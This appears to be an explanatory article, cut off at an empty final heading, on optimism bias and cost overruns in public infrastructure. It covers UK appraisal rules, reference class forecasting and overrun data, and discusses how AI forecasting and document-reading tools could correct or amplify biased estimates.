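# Using AI to assess risk in public infrastructure projects without amplifying optimism bias

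## What is optimism bias in infrastructure planning, and where does AI come in?

Optimism bias is the sincere tendency to underestimate a project's cost, duration and risks, and to overestimate its benefits. It affects small tasks as well as large ones. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students had no reason to mislead anyone, yet they took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted.

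The same error costs more when a government makes it. Ministers approve railways, roads and dams based on forecasts made years ahead. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) compares eight types of project. In every type, the average final cost exceeded the estimate at the final investment decision. HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's rulebook for judging spending proposals, therefore requires officials to raise their estimates of cost and time and lower those of benefit. Governments have also begun to use AI to check forecasts. Whether this helps depends on what the AI learns from, and optimists wrote much of the available material.

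### One railway, from first estimate to final bill

The example here is an imaginary railway to a new town, with twenty miles of track, a tunnel and three stations. It follows the project stages used in Britain.

The railway's promoters make their argument in a business case, which gives the costs, benefits, timetable and risks to whoever must approve the money. HM Treasury asks for three versions. In the strategic outline case, the promoters explain why the town needs a transport project and cut a long list of options (buses, a road, the railway) to a short one. In the outline business case, they choose the railway after more detailed analysis. In the full business case, which follows the bidding, they set out the commercial, financial and management arrangements for building the line.

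Suppose engineers first estimate that a railway will cost £1 billion. Officials must now add an uplift, a percentage that corrects for the expected overrun. They should base it on their own organisation's past forecasting errors, or on the Treasury's generic figures if they have no such record. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies an uplift of 66%, the upper bound for non-standard civil engineering, to a £100 million scheme. The same uplift would raise the railway's estimate to £1.66 billion.

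The uplift shrinks as the project team removes risks. Suppose boreholes show that the tunnel would run through wet sand, which would add £300 million, and the engineers move the planned route at a cost of £100 million. Under the Treasury's method (its own example has the same proportions), officials subtract the £300 million from the uplift, leaving £360 million, and add the £100 million to the estimate, bringing it to £1.1 billion. The total falls to £1.46 billion before construction begins. The rule is reasonable, since a team that has really removed a risk should not keep budgeting for it. But the people preparing the case judge how much risk they have removed, so the optimism that the uplift was meant to correct can lead them to reduce it too much.

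Ministers approve £1.1 billion, and the department counts the £360 million as contingency, an allowance for remaining risks. The line opens late and costs £1.54 billion, excluding inflation. The overrun is 40% against the estimate at approval, 54% against the first estimate, and about 5.5% against the approval estimate plus contingency. All three figures are correct, so an overrun figure means little unless it is reported with the decision point it is measured from and what the forecast included.

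### Where the reviewers look

Meanwhile, people outside the project team review whether the line is likely to deliver what was promised, a process called project assurance. For the UK's riskiest projects, this is the job of the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), formed in 2025 by merging two older bodies. NISTA's *Integrated Assurance Strategies and Integrated Assurance and Approval Plans* (2026) places these independent reviews between a project's routine technical and financial checks and the work of auditors. The Treasury will not normally approve a major project if it lacks an assurance plan or its team has ignored the plan.

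NISTA calls its main reviews gates and numbers them from 0 to 5. At Gate 2, reviewers test the railway's outline business case. NISTA's *Gate 3 Review* covers the full business case, before anyone awards the contract. Gate 4 assesses readiness for service. Gate 5 typically comes after two years of operation, according to NISTA's *International Gate 5 Review* (2026), when reviewers can check whether the expected passengers are using the railway. All construction takes place between Gates 3 and 4. During construction, a project of this size reports to NISTA every quarter, and NISTA can arrange other reviews.

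NISTA's *Gate 2 Review* gives reviewers a long list of documents to read, including the draft outline business case, the risk register, the financial tracker, the schedule, three months of board papers and the last quarterly return. Most of this material comes from the project's own team. Reviewers have some protection, because the same guidance tells them to look for comparisons with similar projects and for signs that the team made its analysis fit an option it already preferred. They also interview people, who can speak without attribution.

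NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026) asks reviewers to compare the documents with the interviews and then agree on a colour rating. Green means delivery to time, cost and quality looks highly likely, amber means it looks feasible but significant problems need attention, and red means it looks unachievable. The August 2026 guidance calls this rating a Stage Gate Assessment, formerly the delivery confidence assessment. Reviewers normally share their findings each evening with the senior responsible owner, the named official accountable for delivering the line, who may correct facts but may not negotiate the rating. A red rating goes to senior officials, including some at the Treasury, but it does not stop the project, because the reviewers only advise.

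### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The railway's first estimate may have left out the wet sand because the engineers had never tunnelled in that valley and assumed the ground would be like the last place. That would be optimism bias. Or they may have known about the sand, and also known that ministers had about £1 billion to give and that a rival town was asking for less. In that case, the omission was strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

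A business case may read exactly the same whether its over-optimism comes from honest delusion or deception, and HM Treasury's definition of optimism bias covers any systematic over-optimism in an appraisal, whatever the motive. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a change of forecasting method to address honest delusion, and transparency, accountability and better incentives to address deception. A more accurate forecasting tool therefore mainly helps people who want an accurate forecast.

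The new method replaces the inside view with the outside view. Engineers taking the inside view forecast from the railway's own details, such as the length of tunnel and its price per metre, the three stations, and an allowance for surprises. To take the outside view, they set those details aside and look at what happened on similar lines that other people have already finished. Flyvbjerg explains that this accounts better for surprises, because no one can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a railway, but the final costs of finished lines already include whatever went wrong on them.

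### Base rates, P80s and calibration

The simplest product of the outside view is a base rate, the typical result in a group of cases. Flyvbjerg gives one for rail, where final costs averaged 1.40 times the estimate across 264 projects. Applying that ratio to the imaginary line raises its estimate from £1.1 billion to £1.54 billion.

An average doesn't show how widely the possible costs vary, so forecasters also use percentiles. A P50 is the cost that a project has a 50% chance of not exceeding, and a P80 is the cost that it has an 80% chance of not exceeding. A forecaster might use the overruns on twenty similar lines to estimate twenty possible costs for a new one, then rank them from lowest to highest. If the tenth is £1.4 billion and the sixteenth is £1.8 billion, these are roughly the P50 and P80. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* warns against the common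 mistake of reading a P80 as a cost plus or minus 20%. A P80 means there is a 20% chance that the project will cost more, with no limit on how much more.

A P80 can also come from the inside view. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges the team entered for each cost and risk, then calculates the percentiles from the results. If those ranges are too narrow, the P80 will be too low, and readers can't tell this from the label "P80" alone.

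P80 estimates can be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. One railway is not enough to judge this, since a line that exceeds its P80 may be one of the 20% expected to do so. But if a department publishes well-calibrated P80s for fifty lines, about forty should come in at or below them. People do badly at this. Flyvbjerg cites a study in which finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell outside those ranges 67% of the time, rather than the expected 20% or so.

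### Three kinds of AI tool

Outcome-trained forecasters are the closest to the outside view. Their developers collect completed projects and record what planners knew about each at approval (type, length, region, estimated cost), along with its final cost or duration. The model learns to predict that final result, which is called the label. For the new railway, officials would enter the same kinds of details and get back a predicted final cost or duration, or a range. Unlike a plain base rate, the model can give different forecasts for a tunnelled line and a flat one, if the data support the difference. There may well be too few projects for this. Flyvbjerg calls his table of base rates the most comprehensive in the field, but its 264 rail projects would make a very small training set for most kinds of machine learning.

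Delivery monitors are used after a project is approved. They analyze monthly spending, schedule changes and progress reports to warn that, for example, a line will probably miss its opening date or get a red rating within six months. The opening date is a fact, but a red rating is a judgment by reviewers, so a model trained on ratings predicts reviewers' opinions.

Document readers are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to take in text and produce more of it. An official gives one the railway's business case, risk register and board papers, and asks for a list of risks, a check against the guidance or a rating. The model can do this without having been trained on the outturns of past projects. It reads much the same documents as a Gate 2 reviewer but doesn't interview anyone, so it would miss a site engineer's private admission that nobody believes the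 tunnelling schedule.

### How AI could make optimism worse

A tool could repeat the bias of its inputs. If the risk register omits the wet sand, a document reader may summarise it accurately and still leave out £300 million. A monitor that relies on overly optimistic progress reports has the same weakness. Forecasting models trained on outturns are better placed because their data includes the gap between forecast and result, but only if someone recorded the original forecast. Suppose the railway's managers reset its budget to £1.5 billion halfway through construction, and the database keeps only the newer figure. The recorded overrun falls from 40% to under 3%, and the model learns to predict that similar lines will finish nearly on budget.

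An AI tool that repeats a project team's optimism amplifies it only when people count the same opinion twice. For example, the team says that it has dealt with the main risks, and the tool's summary of the team's papers describes those risks as apparently dealt with. An official then takes the summary as independent confirmation and reduces the £360 million.

The other danger is that people stop questioning a biased number because an AI tool produced it. Flyvbjerg made this complaint about Monte Carlo models, which he said "look scientific and objective, but are anything but". He was writing about simulation, not AI, and he blamed the ranges that experts entered rather than the method. But the complaint also applies to any program whose output looks more exact than its inputs justify.

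Experience may not protect officials from anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to influence their own estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which estate agents visited a house and valued it with the help of a ten-page booklet. The booklets differed only in the asking price, which the experimenters had randomly raised or lowered by up to 11%. The agents' valuations followed the asking price, but the agents insisted that it had made no difference. NISTA tells its reviewers to arrive without preconceived ideas about the outcome, and an AI score at the top of their reading pile would give them one. The experiment did not test whether officials defer more to a program's number than to a consultant's.

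Anchoring can also be useful. Because people find it so hard to avoid, Flyvbjerg advises planners to anchor deliberately on the base rate. By the same reasoning, giving an AI forecast too much weight does little harm if the forecast is accurate, so it matters a great deal how accurate these tools are and what they are compared with.

The test for an AI tool is whether it forecasts better than past overruns alone, across many projects whose results its developers did not have when they built it. Comparing it with the promoters' own estimates would be too easy a test, because rail estimates run low on average and a program that only added a third to each would look like an improvement. Past overruns are a fairer benchmark. Anyone with Flyvbjerg's table can multiply £1.1 billion by 1.40, but the answer is exactly right for the imaginary line only because the example assumes an average overrun.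 Overruns on real lines vary, and an AI tool could be useful if it identified which lines will double in price and which will stay close to their estimates.

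## How far do infrastructure forecasts miss, and why?

Past overruns are a useful benchmark only if they have been measured consistently. The best-known collection of overrun data belongs to Flyvbjerg's research group at Oxford. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, compares dams with other kinds of project. It measures each overrun from the estimate at the decision to build, with inflation removed.

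| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share over budget | Mean schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 122% | 97% | 65% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 96% | 77% | 42% |
| Rail | 308 | 41% | 80% | 48% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 38% | 73% | 22% |
| Bridges | 51 | 32% | 71% | 23% |
| Roads | 963 | 24% | 72% | 20% |
| Wind power | 53 | 13% | 64% | 22% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% | 40% | 8% |
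| Solar power | 39 | 1% | 41% | 0% |

The mean cost overrun for dams is 96%, but this is misleading on its own because the median is 32%. The worst case, the Visegrad dam in Bosnia, overran by 5,142%, and without it the mean would be about 77%. Delays are less extreme, with a median of 27% and a maximum of 402%.

Half of rail projects overran by 43% or less and three quarters by 60% or less, according to *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls in Urban Rail and Other Infrastructure* (2013). *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives a mean close to that median, 44.7%, for the 58 lines in the group's early data. Large overruns are therefore typical of rail, whereas a typical dam overruns by a third and a few dams have ruinous overruns.

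A model trained to predict the average will forecast a far larger overrun for a dam than one trained to predict the median. A minister could not learn from either figure that about one dam in ten overruns by 207% or more, so developers need to train the model to produce a range.

Demand forecasts can be worse than cost forecasts. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail lines carried an average of 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast, so road planners did not overestimate demand on average, but half of their forecasts missed by more than 20% in either direction.

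Errors in cost and demand compound. A railway that costs 44.7% more than forecast and carries 51.4% fewer passengers delivers about a third of the promised benefit per pound, if benefits are proportional to passenger numbers. Oxford's Saïd Business School, where Flyvbjerg is based, describes a study of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries whose planners overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%. However, his group usually measures demand in the first year of operation, and some lines may attract more passengers later.

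### The same project can have several overruns

Researchers disagree about the size of the Channel Tunnel's cost overrun. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) puts it at 80% in real terms, compared with 220% for Boston's Big Dig and 1,400% for the Sydney Opera House. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) cites 59% for the tunnel alone and 69% with related projects.

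The disagreement is often about the baseline, the estimate from which the overrun is measured. The imaginary railway in the previous section overran by 40% or 54% depending on this choice, and real cases can differ far more. In 1996, the Dutch government formally decided to build two railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the high-speed HSL-South. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013) argues that the real decision came in 1992, when the government began a planning procedure from which it could no longer withdraw. The Betuweroute overran by 12.7% measured from the 1996 estimate and by 64.6% measured from the 1992 one. HSL-South, which cost €7.17 billion, overran by 110% and 404% respectively, which implies estimates of about €3.4 billion in 1996 and €1.4 billion in 1992.

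Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics of Flyvbjerg's work, argue that the decision to build is too early a baseline and inflates overruns. They would measure from the budget at contract signing instead. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply that a contract baseline suits a study of contractors, but they want to know whether ministers had an accurate figure when they approved the project. They also concede that the real decision often comes before the formal one, which would make their own overrun figures too low. Flyvbjerg's baseline is better for AI tools that inform approvals, because a forecast that ministers will use at approval should be tested against what people knew at approval.

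*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) examines all 276 projects in Swedish records that were finished between 2004 and 2022. Their final costs exceeded the estimates at the government's final go-ahead by 4% on average, with a median of 1%. These figures exclude any increases in the estimates before the go-ahead. Eliasson compiled the data independently of Flyvbjerg's group, but he works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans the projects.

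In an overlapping set of projects, however, cost estimates had risen by almost 60% on average from when the projects first entered the national plan to when they were ready to start. Swedish estimates therefore look either very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on which estimate is used as the baseline. Eliasson also adjusts for construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation, so he finds smaller increases than he would if he adjusted for general inflation.

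A model trained only on the Swedish go-ahead estimates would learn that forecasts are about right, so it would be of little use to a minister choosing between early ideas. Gaps in the records can also make forecasts look more accurate than they were. Flyvbjerg and colleagues criticise an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which lacked early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of these had overrun at that stage. The institute acknowledged that this might understate overruns. If developers filled gaps in training data the same way, the model would treat projects with no early cost data as projects with no early overruns.

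### Bias, deception or bad information?

Flyvbjerg argues that cost forecasts are biased. If planners merely lacked good data, he reasons, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and their forecasts would improve as data and methods improved. But 86% of the 258 transport projects in his group's original dataset cost more than forecast, and he found no improvement in cost forecasts over 70 years.

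Some of this bias is probably honest. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, one member recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. That member already knew about the other teams when he made his own forecast, but had not thought to use what he knew.

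The evidence for strategic misrepresentation comes mainly from interviews. One planner told Flyvbjerg's group, "You know that the budget is too low", and explained that politicians did not want to hear it because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. The transport scholar Martin Wachs had collected similar admissions in the United States more than a decade earlier. These interviews show that some planners understate costs on purpose, but they can't show how much of the average overrun this explains, and the share probably varies between countries. Eliasson accepts that local promoters have much to gain from low estimates, but doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration does, since its budget doesn't depend on them.

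A model trained on the final costs of past projects can learn to correct underestimates whether planners were optimistic or lying. If they underestimate tunnel costs by a third, for example, it can learn to add the difference. Motive matters more once the tool is in use. Honest optimists have no reason to change their behaviour, but a promoter who knows that the tool will add 40% can submit a lower estimate to compensate.

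Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui emphasise changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. On this view, the finished railway often differs from the one in the first estimate because engineers and politicians have changed it along the way. According to Locatelli, Love argues more broadly that optimism and misrepresentation alone cannot adequately explain the overruns, and that the evidence offered for these explanations lacks credibility.

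Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes and bad ground add to costs. But they argue that planners know these things happen, and that the root cause is planners repeatedly budgeting too little for them. They also cite one of Love's own studies, in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects overran even when measured against the contract price. The dispute is partly about what "cause" means, since Love's side would blame the imaginary railway's overrun on the wet sand, while Flyvbjerg's would blame whoever budgeted for dry ground.

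The Swedish data partly support the view that early information is simply poor. Half of the early estimates rose by 20% or less before the projects were ready to start, and the most common change was close to zero. But a minority rose so much that the average increase was almost 60%. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost.

Suppose planners estimate that ten railways will cost £1 billion each. Nine do, but the tenth runs into very poor ground and costs £5 billion. The ten lines cost £14 billion in total, a 40% overrun, even though each estimate was the most likely figure and no planner lied. This would still count as optimism bias under HM Treasury's broad definition, but telling the planners to be less hopeful would not show them which line would overrun.

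Eliasson mainly blames lock-in, the failure to reconsider a project once it has entered the plan. Sweden revises its plan every four years and usually drops a few projects at most, often none. Landowners and municipalities know this, so they can demand costly additions in return for their cooperation.

If scope changes drive overruns, a model needs data on what changed and how much each change cost. Swedish project reports rarely, if ever, include this information. A model given only the first estimate and the final cost can't distinguish an added station from a forecasting error. It also lacks data on ground that nobody has drilled, and Eliasson argues that no method can accurately cost a project that is still only vaguely defined. At that stage, a model could at best give a cost range that reflects the uncertainty.

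### How unbiased estimates can still produce overruns

Flyvbjerg's argument from the direction of the errors leaves out the effect of project selection. Final costs are known only for projects that get built, and governments tend to choose projects that look cheap for what they offer. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that this selection is enough to produce overruns on average, even if the estimates for all the candidates are unbiased.

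Suppose four towns each want a railway, and each railway would in fact cost £1 billion.

| Town | Estimate | True cost | Error if built |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.8 billion | £1 billion | 25% over |
| B | £0.9 billion | £1 billion | 11% over |
| C | £1.1 billion | £1 billion | 9% under |
| D | £1.2 billion | £1 billion | 17% under |

The estimates are correct on average, at £1 billion. The ministry can afford two lines and picks those with the lowest estimates, A and B. It budgets £1.7 billion and pays £2 billion, an overrun of 18%. With money for only one line, it would pick A and overrun by 25%, so tougher competition for funding makes the overrun worse. Lines C and D would have come in under budget, but they never enter the records because they aren't built.

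Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the effect might be in practice using 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 proposals that then appeared to offer the best value. The selected projects overran by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. These results fall within the 0% to 50% range of average overruns in the 21 studies the paper cites.

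The simulation undercuts Flyvbjerg's statistical test. He and his colleagues rejected random error as an explanation because underestimates were far more common than overestimates among completed projects, but selection would produce the same pattern. The simulation doesn't prove that selection caused any real overrun, and Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs. Selection is also a much weaker explanation for the extreme cases. For selection alone to account for Visegrad, someone would have had to accidentally estimate the dam at about a fiftieth of its true cost.

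Selection is the hardest of these explanations for machine learning to handle, because the training data contain only the chosen projects. A model that learned from A and B to add 18% would raise D's estimate to about £1.41 billion, although its true cost is £1 billion. Adding the same percentage to every candidate would leave their ranking unchanged, so the ministry would still pick A and B. An uplift of this kind can therefore correct the total budget without improving the choice of projects.

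A model could do better by predicting cost from a line's length, type and terrain, and giving little weight to the promoters' estimate. In this example it would predict the cost of all four lines correctly, because the two completed ones both cost £1 billion. Real lines are less alike, so some forecasts would be wrong. If ministers choose projects because an AI tool has forecast a low cost, they will tend to pick the ones whose cost it underestimated, so even an unbiased tool would seem optimistic.

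### Could ignorance be useful?

Supporters of the "hiding hand" thesis argue that underestimates aren't always a problem, because an accurate forecast might stop a good project. *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, 2025) describes the thesis as the idea that planners who don't foresee the difficulties start projects they would otherwise have avoided, then find creative solutions and sometimes deliver greater benefits than anyone expected.

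This defends some overruns more than it explains why they occur. If it held generally, benefits should also tend to exceed forecasts. The road figures fit that loosely, but the rail figures contradict it, since passenger numbers were about half the forecast. Mariani and colleagues conclude that real projects include both patterns and that neither dominates.

The thesis points to a weakness in any model trained on cost alone. Such a model would count a line as a failure if it cost 40% more than forecast, even if it attracted twice as many passengers as forecast. To tell that line apart from one that is merely expensive, developers would need records of benefits, which are harder to collect than records of cost.

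### Projects that seem unique

People who think their project is unique have little reason to look at past overruns. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested whether this belief is associated with worse results. They asked the managers of 219 completed projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

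Among the 167 projects with usable cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an overrun of 76% or more rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. The researchers found no significant link between the score and delays or benefits, but they had less data on those. They also looked for precedents for the 59 projects that scored seven or higher and found similar earlier or concurrent work for every one.

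All 219 were IT projects, though, and 213 were private, so the result may not carry over to public railways. The managers also gave their ratings after the work was finished, and someone whose budget has just doubled may well decide that the project was unusual. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't statistically rule this out. They argue that perceived uniqueness more likely caused poor performance than the reverse, partly because the ratings also correlated with features such as unknowns in the design.

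A developer might still want to use perceived uniqueness as a warning sign, perhaps by asking managers to rate it or by searching business cases for claims that a project is the first of its kind. Managers would have to give their ratings before the project is approved. Later ratings would include information about the outcome, a fault known as leakage, and the model's test results would look better than its forecasts are.

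### Hong Kong's underspending

Oxford Global Projects' *AI in action* (2022) reports that Hong Kong's public works typically come in 15% under budget and that only about 10% of projects overrun. The firm studied these records for an AI early-warning system it helped develop for the city. The pattern may not hold for every project type or baseline. Locatelli lists three averages for the same 25 Hong Kong roads: 11% over, 6% over and 1% under.

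The Netherlands falls in between. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives an average overrun of 16.5%, with 32% of projects finishing up to 20% below their estimates. The worldwide average overrun for rail has also changed as the data have grown, from 44.7% in the early sample to 34% in the enlarged set of 806 transport projects described in *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013), and then to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 41%.

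Hong Kong's underspending is hard to reconcile with the idea that planners everywhere set budgets too low. Its planners may still be optimistic, though, because a generous contingency could cover their mistakes. The imaginary railway would have finished under budget too if ministers had set aside £1.8 billion. A 15% underspend is also a forecasting error, and the government could have used that money elsewhere.

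A model trained on European railways would probably do badly in Hong Kong, where it might add 40% to budgets that are already too large. A model trained in Hong Kong could make the opposite mistake in Europe. Adding the country as an input would help only if the training data included enough projects from each country and developers recorded whether each budget already included a contingency.

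## How well does correcting forecasts with past overruns work without AI?

Officials can correct a forecast using little more than a ranked list of past overruns. The usual method, reference class forecasting, adjusts a new project's estimate using the spread of overruns on comparable finished projects. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky set out the idea in 1979. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi turned it into a procedure for Britain's Department for Transport.

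### From past overruns to an uplift

The forecaster first chooses a reference class of past projects, which must be large enough for statistical analysis and narrow enough that the projects are comparable to the new one. For British rail, Flyvbjerg and Cowi selected 46 lines that had been planned and built under similar rules and contracts. They put metros, trams and high-speed lines in the same class because statistical tests found similar risks of overrun. The class for roads had 172 projects.

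The forecaster then calculates each project's overrun, adjusted for inflation and measured from the estimate at the decision to build, and ranks the results. Among the roads, 40% of projects overran by 10% or less, and 80% overran by 32% or less.

Next, whoever is paying decides what risk of overrun to accept. Statistics can't settle this, because it depends on how much trouble an overrun would cause. A department that accepts a 20% risk on a road looks up the overrun that 80% of past roads stayed within, and adds that 32% to the estimate. Flyvbjerg gives these uplifts from the 2004 work:

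| Project type | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, applies the rail figures to a line estimated at £4 billion. Investors who accept a 50% risk of overrun add 40%, or £1.6 billion, for a budget of £5.6 billion, while those who accept only a 10% risk add 68%, or £2.7 billion, for a budget of £6.7 billion. The extra £1.1 billion pays for the same railway and only reduces the chance of needing more money later. Each percentage point of risk reduction costs more as the risk falls, from about £23 million per point between 50% and 20% to about £44 million per point between 20% and 10%.

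Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for funders with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others, and the 80% or 90% level for a project that has to stand alone. But a funder with a large portfolio needs to budget for the mean overrun, so the 50% level is safe only where the median is close to the mean, as it is for rail. For dams, a few very large overruns pull the mean far above the median, so a ministry that budgeted for many dams at the 50% level should expect to run short.

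The method doesn't use a project's details, so every project in a class gets the same uplift. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if the project's managers had evidence that they forecast costs significantly better than their predecessors.

### How far to trust the project's own estimate

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a version of the method that keeps some of the forecaster's own judgement. It pulls the estimate towards the average cost of the class, and pulls harder when the forecaster has a poor record:

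forecast = class mean + r × (own estimate − class mean)

Here r is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the actual results, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose the forecaster expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6. The estimate is $3 billion below the average, and the formula keeps 60% of that gap, so the corrected forecast is $7 billion minus $1.8 billion, or $5.2 billion. It would be $7 billion if r were 0 and $4 billion if r were 1.

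Few people have forecast enough railways for their r to be measured, so someone often has to estimate it by judgment. An overly generous guess of 0.9 would lower the forecast to $4.3 billion, removing most of the correction.

The formula's deeper weakness is that correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with results, not whether they are too low. If an engineer's estimates always came to exactly two-thirds of the final cost, r would be 1, and the formula would leave her $4 billion estimate unchanged even though the line was going to cost $6 billion.

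A sounder version compares her estimate with the average *estimate* for the class. If the railways that cost $7 billion on average had an average estimate of $5 billion, her $4 billion estimate is only $1 billion below average. If r is 0.6 and estimates vary about as much as final costs, the forecast becomes $6.4 billion. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reduce the problem by having forecasters study the results of past projects before choosing a figure, but they expect even that figure to be optimistic.

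### Britain's rules since 2002

In 2002, the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British public projects for the Treasury and found that capital costs had exceeded estimates by 38% on average. The 2003 edition of the Green Book then told officials to make explicit adjustments for optimism, based on data from past projects. From August 2004, councils seeking government money for transport projects had to apply the uplifts that Flyvbjerg and Cowi had calculated.

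Unlike the transport uplifts for roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, the Treasury's generic uplifts came without probabilities. The Treasury took its range for non-standard civil engineering, 6% to 66%, from Mott MacDonald's review, which wasn't based on a probability distribution. So the 66% added to the imaginary railway's first estimate can't be read as a P80 or any other percentile.

Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram was the first project to go through the new procedure, in October 2004. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance. Consultants reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. They warned that even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the decision-to-build stage and the tram hadn't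 yet reached an outline business case.

Edinburgh's tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed, so the comparison is rough, and one project exceeding its P80 estimate isn't enough to show that the uplift was wrong. But the consultants were right to worry about using the uplift so early.

HM Treasury's current Green Book, the 2026 edition, says that officials "must account for optimism bias by making explicit adjustments at the outset". They use their organisation's average past error or, failing that, the generic percentages in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*. They should also consider the errors on similar proposals. The section on optimism bias doesn't mention reference class forecasting by name. It requires much the same data, but leaves out the step of choosing an acceptable risk of overrun and reading the uplift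 from a distribution.

Using the average error makes sense for a government that pays for hundreds of projects. It also makes up for the Green Book's definition of a central estimate as the most likely value, which doesn't account for the few very bad projects that Eliasson found in Sweden. It protects any single project much less, which is one reason to keep a reserve.

The Green Book also describes an outside view that doesn't use the promoters' estimate. To find a P90 for a road, officials rank comparable roads by cost and take the cost at the 90th percentile. A promoter can't influence that figure by submitting a low estimate. But the roads have to be alike in length and difficulty, whereas a list of percentage overruns can include projects of very different sizes.

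### Hong Kong tries it on its roads

The Hong Kong government commissioned a trial of the method in 2012. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) reports the results. Hon was the senior civil servant responsible for the city's public works, so the researchers were not independent of the government whose forecasts they studied.

They collected records of the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million. Hong Kong records an estimate when it accepts a project in principle, another when it sets resources aside for design work, and a third when the project is ready for tender. The researchers calculated an uplift for each stage:

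| Stage | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Design | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Ready for tender | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

The early cost estimate needs an uplift of 44% to have an 80% chance of covering the final cost (P80), while the estimate at tender needs only 14%. Applying the tender uplift to an early estimate would leave a project badly short of money, a mistake the Edinburgh consultants warned about.

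Costs exceeded early estimates by an average of 11% on the 25 Hong Kong projects and 20% on 863 roads in 34 countries, though with so few Hong Kong projects, this difference could be due to chance. Cost overruns were clearly less common in Hong Kong, affecting seven in ten projects rather than nine in ten. Delays were longer there, averaging 58% against 38%, but this difference could also be due to chance.

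Hong Kong's overruns varied more widely than those elsewhere, so its projects need a larger uplift to have a high chance of staying within budget. The city's P50 for early estimates is slightly lower than Britain's for roads (13% against 15%), but its P80 is much higher (44% against 32%).

All these overruns are measured from a base estimate that excludes contingency. When the researchers added the contingency back, they found early budgets had been too high, which fits the city's record of underspending.

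To check the uplifts, Flyvbjerg and colleagues removed each of the 18 projects with suitable early estimates in turn, recalculated the uplift from the remaining projects and checked whether it would have covered the removed project's overrun. The P50 uplift was enough in nine cases and the P80 uplift in 14 (78%). They conclude that the reference class is robust.

The P50 result, however, was guaranteed by the method. If 18 projects are ranked from lowest to highest overrun and one of the lowest nine is removed, the median of the remaining 17 is the overrun of the project originally ranked tenth. This is higher than the removed project's overrun, so the uplift covers it. If one of the highest nine is removed, the median is the overrun of the project ranked ninth, so the uplift falls short. The uplift therefore covers nine of the 18 projects whatever the size of the overruns, provided that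 the ninth and tenth differ. The P80 result is nearly as fixed, because the researchers' way of calculating percentiles could only have given 13 or 14 out of 18. A real test would set the uplift using older projects and check it on newer ones.

### Have corrected forecasts proved accurate?

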